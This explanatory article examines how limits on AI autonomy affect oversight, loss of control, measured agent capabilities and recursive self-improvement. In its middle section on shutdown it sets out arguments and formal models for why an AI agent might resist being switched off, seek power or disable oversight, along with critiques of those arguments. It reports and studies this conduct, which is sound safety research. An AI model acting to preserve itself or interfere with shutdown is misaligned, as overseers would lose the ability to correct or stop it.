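# How limits on the autonomy of AI systems shape the course of advanced AI

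## What it means to limit an AI system's autonomy

The autonomy of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the extent to which it decides and acts without a person's involvement. A chatbot has little autonomy because it answers a message and then waits for the next one. In recent years companies have used the same kind of model to build agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and reacting to the results. An agent can work for hours or days before anyone looks at what it has done. People who study AI disagree about how much autonomy to allow. Some want strict limits, some would loosen the limits as systems prove reliable, and some expect limits to fail or to do more harm than good. Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI improves over the years and whether people keep the power to correct it.

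### Autonomy, capability and agency

Suppose a company wants to use a capable language model to help repair a fault in its billing software. It could use the model as a chatbot, where a programmer pastes in some code, reads the suggested fix and types it in herself. It could use the model as a coding agent that opens the files and drafts a change, then waits for her approval before altering anything. That wait is an approval gate, a point at which an AI system must wait for authorization before it acts. Or the company could tell the agent to keep the billing system working, give it the passwords, and check on it at the end of the week.

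The model's capability, meaning how well it performs tasks regardless of its freedom to act, is the same in all three arrangements. So is its generality, the range of tasks it can handle. Only autonomy has to change between the coding agent and the week-long agent, which can use the same tools but stops asking for approval. The move from chatbot to coding agent gives the model both more tools and more freedom. Many researchers use the word agency for the range of actions a system can take. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats agency as a matter of which actions are open to a system, and autonomy as a matter of who reviews and approves them. Autonomy determines whether a programmer must approve a deletion, but approval doesn't make the deletion reversible, and a database with no backup would still be lost.

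*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent", and the leading companies define it differently. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic's depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. A coding agent that asks before each change fits Anthropic's definition better. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead grades four properties separately: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. It notes that one model's profile can vary greatly with its tools and environment, so a safety test of the model alone may reveal little about an agent built on it that works for a week.

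Autonomy also has a drawback, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*: "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight."

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by what remains for the user to do.

| User's role | Division of work | How the user can intervene |
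|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel | The user edits the agent's work directly and can take over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent plans and acts over long stretches, asking for advice and preferences | The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
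| Approver | The agent turns to the user only for blockers and consequential actions | The user supplies a password, or gives a yes or no |
| Observer | The agent makes every decision and works around obstacles | The user reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

The billing chatbot has an operator. The week-long agent has an approver if it is ever required to stop and ask, and an observer if not. The coding agent is harder to place. Its programmer gives approvals, but an approver in this scheme hears only about exceptions. She sees every change, so her control is closer to that of an operator or a collaborator.

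Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, because a developer can decide how much the user takes part even when the agent's capabilities and environment are fixed. They illustrate this by describing how one computer-using agent, with the same tools, would handle the same request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) at all five levels of autonomy. They did not test this in an experiment, but the claim seems right at least for reducing autonomy, since a developer can make a very capable agent stop and ask without retraining the model.

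Capability also limits autonomy, because a weak agent cannot do difficult work alone. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy reflects this limit. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help. If the agent reaches a set accuracy on every task, it counts as fully autonomous; otherwise the evaluator adds help until it passes. The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs, which falls as capability rises.

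Their definition also allows the "user" to be an AI system, so an agent that reports constantly to a supervising AI could rank low on their scale with no person involved. By the definition at the start, which depends on a person's involvement, the two systems together are highly autonomous.

### Where autonomy becomes dangerous

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) locates the danger in AI systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, by which he means competence at cognitive tasks. He suggests reading AGI, usually "artificial general intelligence", as "autonomous general intelligence". A thermostat is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent, a Go program that beats every human is competent but narrow, and a chatbot may be competent and general but waits for its user. Writing in March 2025, Aguirre held that only humans combined all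 three properties, and that machines that did so could replace people wholesale instead of helping them. He therefore favors "Tool AI", powerful systems that do not combine all three at a high level, and would enforce this limit through caps on computing power and through liability law.

Under this scheme, limiting autonomy appears to sacrifice little, because developers keep the system's competence and breadth and hold back only its independence. But if Feng and colleagues are right that autonomy is a design choice, it is also the easiest of the three properties to restore. The company with the billing fault can turn the coding agent into the week-long agent by switching off a prompt, whereas no setting turns a Go program into a general reasoner. A society that relied on this limit alone would need some way of knowing that nobody had removed it.

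### Where a limit can apply

Limits on autonomy apply to a system's design, its permitted actions, or its role in building other AI systems. A law, a company policy or a treaty can impose any of these limits.

A design limit shapes the system itself. Developers might build non-agentic AI, which answers questions or makes predictions without pursuing goals in the world, or they might train an agent to accept correction.

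Limits on what an AI system is permitted to do don't change the model itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts the factors outside the model into deployment context (the use and the setting), affordances (the ways the system can affect the world) and permissions (what it is authorized to do with those affordances). It concentrates on these factors because researchers still understand too little about the model's capabilities and tendencies. A company can withhold a password from a system without that understanding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

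The remaining kind of limit concerns automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. An agent that designs training runs may affect every later model, including how readily those models accept correction, whereas an agent that repairs billing code affects one company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares company safety frameworks and shows that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all list AI research or self-improvement among the risks they track.

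### Four features of a trajectory

A trajectory is the path of AI development over years, meaning how fast it moves, who controls it and where it ends. Four features of that path matter most for comparing one limit with another.

Aguirre describes a feedback cycle in which AI's success pays for better hardware over years, people using AI produce new models every year or two, and AI systems generate training data over months and build their own tools in days or weeks. If AI's contribution eventually speeds up progress without added human labor or computing power, the acceleration becomes self-sustaining.

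Another consideration is the human ability to correct course. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, the capacity to change one's goals and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. On this account, control comes in degrees and is always held by someone in particular, so one group may have it while another has lost it. The distribution of power therefore matters too. A company might keep its AI systems perfectly obedient and still leave everyone outside the company with less say than before.

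Finally come the benefits gained or delayed, such as medicines that arrive sooner or later.

A single limit can push these features in different directions. If a laboratory must get approval before its AI agents change how it trains the next model, research slows, but reviewers get a chance to catch bad changes. The reviewers also gain a lot of influence, and people wait longer for any useful products the next model would have made possible.

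### Loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. Official definitions vary in how permanent it must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. In response to such differences, Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees: deviation, which people can contain fairly easily; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

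Loss of control can happen passively or actively. In the passive case, people hand over decisions, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to step in. A billing company faces a small version of this when the last programmer who understood its code retires. Chin and colleagues stress that AI far below superhuman level can cause this kind of loss. In the active case, the system works against oversight, for instance by disabling the means of stopping it.

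### Why an agent may resist being stopped

The argument for expecting active resistance is that resisting would help an AI system achieve its goal, even if the system has no survival instinct. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so if it can foresee someone switching it off, actions that keep it running score higher by its own measure. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, extends the reasoning to acquiring resources, making copies and resisting any change to the goal, but grants exceptions for odd goals such as turning oneself off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats, is "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The general claim, due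 to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and called instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal.

A mathematical version comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues. Imagine that an agent can end up in any one of ten lasting states, one of which is "off", and that someone assigns rewards to the ten at random. "Off" comes out best one time in ten, and in the other nine cases the best plan avoids it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the theorem for an agent that can enter a room on the right, enter a room on the left with fewer options, or shut down. For most ways of assigning rewards, the probability P that the best policy makes each move ranks as

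P(right) ≥ P(left) ≥ P(shutdown),

however heavily the agent discounts future reward. Shutdown comes last because it leads nowhere except to itself. The result concerns optimal policies, though, and developers do not choose rewards at random.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's model is closer to an actual off-switch. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g, or interfere and lower the probability to f. Let U be the value to the agent of what follows if nobody presses the button, and S the value of what follows if somebody does. With pressing probability p, the agent expects

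pS + (1 − p)U = U − p(U − S).

Whenever U exceeds S, a smaller p is better, so the agent interferes. Thornley proves the point from weaker assumptions than this arithmetic uses, but the proof relies heavily on the assumption that the agent cares about outcomes and is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks these arguments prove less than their proponents need. Real agents may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences, and what serves one goal may not serve the whole set. It is even harder to show that agents would cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would itself frustrate many goals. Thorstad also gives the example of a dog that would rather keep something foul in its mouth but drops it when asked. An agent that prefers to carry on may likewise prefer to stop once someone tells it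 to. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. The claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth, on this view, but may have little predictive value except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

The experimental evidence does not settle the question. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated active loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the strength of the evidence, much of which comes from artificial settings, and does not measure how likely active loss of control is.

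In Thornley's model, an agent interferes with shutdown only if it prefers to carry on and has some action that makes shutdown less likely. A limit therefore has to target either the preference, through the agent's design, or the action, through its permissions. A billing agent with no access to its own servers or logs, for example, has far fewer ways to interfere. But Omohundro predicted that an intelligent system would treat any barrier to self-modification as a problem to solve. If the same holds for barriers around an off-switch, permission limits that contain one model may not contain its more capable successor.

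## How independently AI systems act today

Because an agent's capability and its autonomy can differ, they need separate measurements, and the best-known numbers concern capability.

### The task horizon

The most widely cited measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed grading a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a task takes a skilled person. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks and, for most of them, takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, without human help, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. If t is the human time and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

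P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance of success is one half, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon. If β is 1, the chance rises to 80% for tasks a quarter as long.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

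The length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own has grown quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. The time it takes for task length to double fell from about seven months to about four.

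By then METR was running out of hard tasks. It needs tasks that a model fails in order to locate that model's horizon, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set contained few of them for the newest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up of early 2026 was real. METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, only as "at least" 16 hours, and marked all measurements above that level as unreliable.

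In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that adds much longer tasks. The latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which is based on an account in The Information. The models did much worse on the update's new tasks that call for judgment. METR had them design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

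In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Witkin argued that METR's time-horizon measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. A computer can score every task in the original set, no task involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin also considers the sample of human testers small and biased. METR concedes much of this. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and also when graders assess the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. The criticism seems decisive against reading a one-week horizon as the ability to do a week of someone's job, but it has less force against comparisons between models, since the models attempt the same tasks.

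Nor does the horizon measure autonomy, since a company could give an agent with a one-week horizon no freedom at all.

### What an agent's code allows

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposed assessing an agent's autonomy from its orchestration code, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools and controls how it runs. An inspector scores the code for the agent's possible impact and for human oversight of it. Cihon and colleagues demonstrated the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on a few applications. Inspecting code is cheaper and less risky than a live test because nobody has to run the agent.

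An inspection of the billing agent described earlier could establish that the agent holds the database password and that every deletion waits for approval. It couldn't establish whether the programmer reads the requests before she approves them, and it wouldn't show how well the model would cope if she removed the approval requirement.

### How people use agents

Usage records fill part of that gap. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions, including sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. It timed each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

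The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

Claude Code's default setting makes users approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Newer users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did so about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the rate exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic infers that experienced users had shifted from vetting each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, this resembles a move from operator toward consultant. The records are consistent with Anthropic's explanation, although a user who never interrupts may be watching closely or not watching at all.

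Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex work (67% of actions) than for the simplest work (87%), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. A Claude model made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any review that took place outside its own systems.

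Anthropic concludes from such records that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It contrasts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the longest turns in Claude Code, about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. The five hours are a person's working time, while the 42 minutes are the agent's, and since agents often work several times faster than people, a 42-minute turn could contain hours of human work. Anthropic's better evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumping when a new model came out. If ability alone had held the agents back, each release should have produced a jump. The smooth growth suggests that users were learning to trust the agent or giving it more ambitious work, though improvements to the product could have contributed.

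### AI-written code

The companies that build these models also use them heavily for their own research. By October 2026, each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's production code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is probably a slight underestimate, because the figure counts only lines that Anthropic could attribute to Claude, and the remainder includes files generated by other software. The typical Anthropic engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code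 measure quantity, not quality.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how independently it works. According to Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, covered by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's contribution. The share of changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and a person still checked every change before release. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called the 75% figure "meaningless" now that AI influences every part of the code the company touches, as Hindustan Times reported in *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

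### Research tasks completed alone

Success rates on whole tasks are more informative. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, the company estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work made a large difference:

| Research work at OpenAI | Tasks agents completed unaided |
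|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The article also reports a warning that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

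OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The method also has limits. According to an earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, and the analysis left out uncertain cases. In the six months before that report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

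Anthropic reports a higher figure. In May 2026, Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model graded the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Anthropic sorted its tasks by how open-ended they were, while OpenAI sorted its tasks by length, so the two rates can't be used to rank the companies' models.

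These rates look low compared with METR's one-week horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers are new to each task, and Naam grants that an expert might be up to ten times faster.

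Using an 80% success threshold also widens the gap. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's October rates, with three and six hours representing the two ranges, gives an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes but a 50% horizon of nearly two and a half hours. The horizons differ this much because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. That pattern would arise if many failures had little to do with length, for example because a request was vague or a tool broke. Naam raises OpenAI's figure to allow for such cases, but nobody outside the company can check how many there were. Even the 50% horizon for OpenAI's agents is far short of a working week, so METR's horizon is a poor guide to the length of real research tasks that a company can delegate without supervision.

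### Choosing what to do next

AI agents perform best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast.

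To test models' judgment, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

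Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so a model could win with any sensible suggestion. On 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore evidence that models are improving, but it does not show that their judgment is better than researchers'.

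Anthropic also let a team of agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

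OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labor. Infobae reports that those working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Whether this help speeds up AI progress depends on what else slows research down.

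### The oversight gap

If agents do more of the research, someone has to know whether people can still check it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a company's research needs and how much it achieves. Suppose that agents produce 400 changes a week that deserve careful review. The staff have the time and expertise to review 300 but, under pressure to ship, review only 200, so the gap is 200. Hiring more reviewers would raise the company's capacity, but the gap would stay the same if managers' pressure to hurry still kept the number of careful reviews at 200.

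Automation can narrow or widen the gap between how much work AI agents produce and how much people can check. Agents leave detailed logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's, and they free researchers to spend time on review. But they also produce more work per day, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to spot an error.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend using several together, since none is reliable alone. Their main suggestions for companies are as follows.

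| Purpose | Easier to collect | Harder to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Compare automation in safety research and capabilities research | Tests of AI on research tasks; staff surveys | Randomized trials comparing people with AI |
| Track the effects on oversight | AI use in high-stakes decisions; researchers' use of time; lists of what AI systems may do | Incidents of AI subversion; retrospective studies of how well oversight worked |
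| Track how much research AI has taken over | Number of researchers; division of computing power; capital's share of research spending | Researchers' use of time |

A rise in defects in AI's work would be especially worrying if AI were also being used for more high-stakes decisions. Some of the information about AI's use and defects is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

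The companies' figures on code and completed tasks mostly measure how much work AI has taken over. On oversight, Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. It also examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before release. This is a rare measurement of what a company's checks had missed, but it does not show how often human reviewers now miss errors introduced by AI.

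## Limits on AI systems that build AI systems

Suppose a company's agents find a cheaper way to train a model. The company spends the savings on training a more capable successor, which finds further savings that the earlier agents would have missed. Many writers call this feedback loop between AI capability and AI research recursive self-improvement. Some apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own progress, and others only to technology that has fully automated that progress.

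The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. But each round of improvement may yield less than the one before, because researchers find the easy gains first and experiments still need computers and time. Two mathematical models from September 2026 give the conditions under which gains grow or shrink from round to round. Both account for people taking part in the process, so they can help predict what would happen if a rule made AI agents wait for a person's approval.

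### When the loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a model built from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that results from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held constant. If a laboratory hires 1% more researchers and makes discoveries 0.5% faster as a result, the elasticity of discovery with respect to researchers is 0.5. In calculus notation, the elasticity of Y with respect to X is ∂ log Y / ∂ log X.

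The model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when it takes less computing power to train an AI system to a given level of capability. If A is the level of efficiency and Ȧ is the speed at which research adds to it, efficiency grows at the rate Ȧ/A. With human labor and computing power held constant, progress accelerates and sustains itself if a 1% rise in A raises Ȧ by more than 1%, because the growth rate then increases as A increases. If Ȧ rises by less than 1%, the growth rate falls and progress gradually fizzles out.

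Efficiency influences the speed of discovery in two ways. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, no matter who is looking for them. Let s be the elasticity for this effect. Greater efficiency also makes AI systems more capable, with elasticity c, and more capable systems speed up discovery, with elasticity d. A 1% rise in A therefore raises capability by c% and, through capability, raises the speed of discovery by c × d%. Acceleration sustains itself when

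s + c × d > 1.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, s is well below 1, which is why those industries need more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. AI would have to make up the difference for the sum to reach 1. If s were 0.4 and c × d were 0.5, the sum would be 0.9 and an initial boost would fade. Better research agents that raised c × d to 0.7 would bring the sum to 1.1, even if people still did much of the work. A laboratory could also automate all its research and still have a sum below 1, so Good's conclusion doesn't follow from automation alone.

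A limit on autonomy acts mainly on d. Suppose every experiment needs a person's approval and the company has a fixed number of reviewers. More capable agents might propose better experiments, but the company could not run many more of them. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a similar shortage of human labor, which would arise if agents could do only some parts of research and lacked, for instance, the taste to choose good problems. A rule that reserves decisions for people would create the same kind of shortage by design.

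These elasticities can also change as research advances, so an acceleration may be temporary. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each cost $50 million, with agents good at improving only one of them. Even if agents cut that process's cost to zero, the total would fall only from $100 million to $50 million. Efficiency would double and then stall until someone improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

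For similar reasons, AI systems might improve rapidly at the narrow skills that AI research requires and more slowly at other work. The loop could then accelerate inside a company before the wider economy showed much sign of it.

### An estimate of the loop's strength

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three terms:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

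If progress is steady, the return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are assumed to triple every year, so the ratio is 1. Capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of model performance from the research organization Epoch AI. The relationship between computing power and index scores gives about 6.5 for the last term. Research effort must therefore rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each additional unit on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one unit higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

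No study has measured that response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 units, a fourfold gain is about 9% per unit, well below 15%.

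The fourfold figure is probably too high. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes an Anthropic survey of 130 employees in which the typical respondent also estimated a fourfold increase in output. Anthropic acknowledges that its figures likely overstate the gain. Research also needs computing power, so making people faster at their tasks does not speed it up by the same factor. If AI had only doubled research productivity over those 16 units, the gain per unit would be about 4%.

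Other assumptions could reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 study of pretraining, which estimated that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They also cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. Changing only that figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, and an estimate of 9% would exceed it. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the model assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

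The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising. So their calculation is a reason to doubt that AI progress had become self-sustaining by mid-2026, but it is weak evidence of how close the threshold was.

### What reaches the next model

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a closely related condition and pays more attention to what happens between an agent's discovery and the next model. An agent may find a better training method that then fails a test, waits in a queue or never gets into a training run. Operational closure, written χ, is the share of AI-made research gains that passes through review, testing and training into the next system. Burtsev combines it with two other quantities. The gain, a, measures how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing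 got lost on the way. The hardening, σ, measures how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. Together they give a reproduction number,

R = χa / σ,

which resembles the number that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If R is below 1, its effects shrink.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that a discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and call this lead ξ. Let v be the speed at which the laboratory is making progress. Being further ahead makes the next step more difficult, which reduces the lead at the rate vσξ. Better AI tools also speed up research, which adds to the lead at the rate vχaξ. Leaving delays aside for the moment, the lead changes at the rate

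vχaξ − vσξ = vσ(R − 1)ξ,

so it grows if R exceeds 1 and shrinks otherwise. The speed v multiplies both terms. A company that spends more on researchers or computers can raise v and make progress faster, but in this simple model extra spending does not move R across the threshold. Burtsev allows that computing power could also raise R if it strengthened the gain or let more results through the pipeline.

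Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Heavy spending can produce rapid progress even when R is below 1, and a loop whose R has just passed 1 may grow too slowly for anyone to notice.

Mandatory human review can lower the loop's closure or lengthen the delay before an improvement helps with further research. Closure falls when reviewers reject useful changes or never get to them. If they approve every useful change but take a month to do it, closure stays the same and the delay grows. Closure is also distinct from autonomy. Burtsev points out that a process involving many people can have high closure if they evaluate AI's contributions efficiently, and a highly autonomous process can have low closure if most of its output fails testing. A good reviewer who catches errors before an expensive training run might even raise closure.

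### Five trajectories

Burtsev simulates how capability would develop for different values of the gain. Capability, x, runs from 0 for today's systems to 1 for the most that the current research paradigm can achieve. Burtsev places AGI at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI), a level substantially beyond it, at 0.8. Hardening is β/(1 − x), with the exponent β set to 2, so progress slows sharply as x approaches 1. Closure is χ = 1/(1 + e^(−10x)), which starts at 0.5 and rises toward 1 as AI improves. The simulation assumes that an improvement takes six months to feed back into research.

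| Scenario | Gain | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 53 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 12 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

These trajectories are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the baseline speed so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, in line with expert surveys from 2023 and 2025. He has no direct measurements of the gain, the hardening exponent or the closure curve. The 72-year interval follows from these choices. Without feedback, reaching capability x takes 24x/(1 − x) years, which is 24 years for x = 0.5 and 96 years for x = 0.8.

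The comparison between rows is more informative. The strongest feedback shortens the time to AGI by a factor of about five, but it shortens the interval between AGI and ASI by a factor of 160. Feedback builds up, so its effect is greatest late in the process. If something like this is true, two forecasters could roughly agree on when AGI will arrive but disagree greatly about how much time people will then have to correct mistakes.

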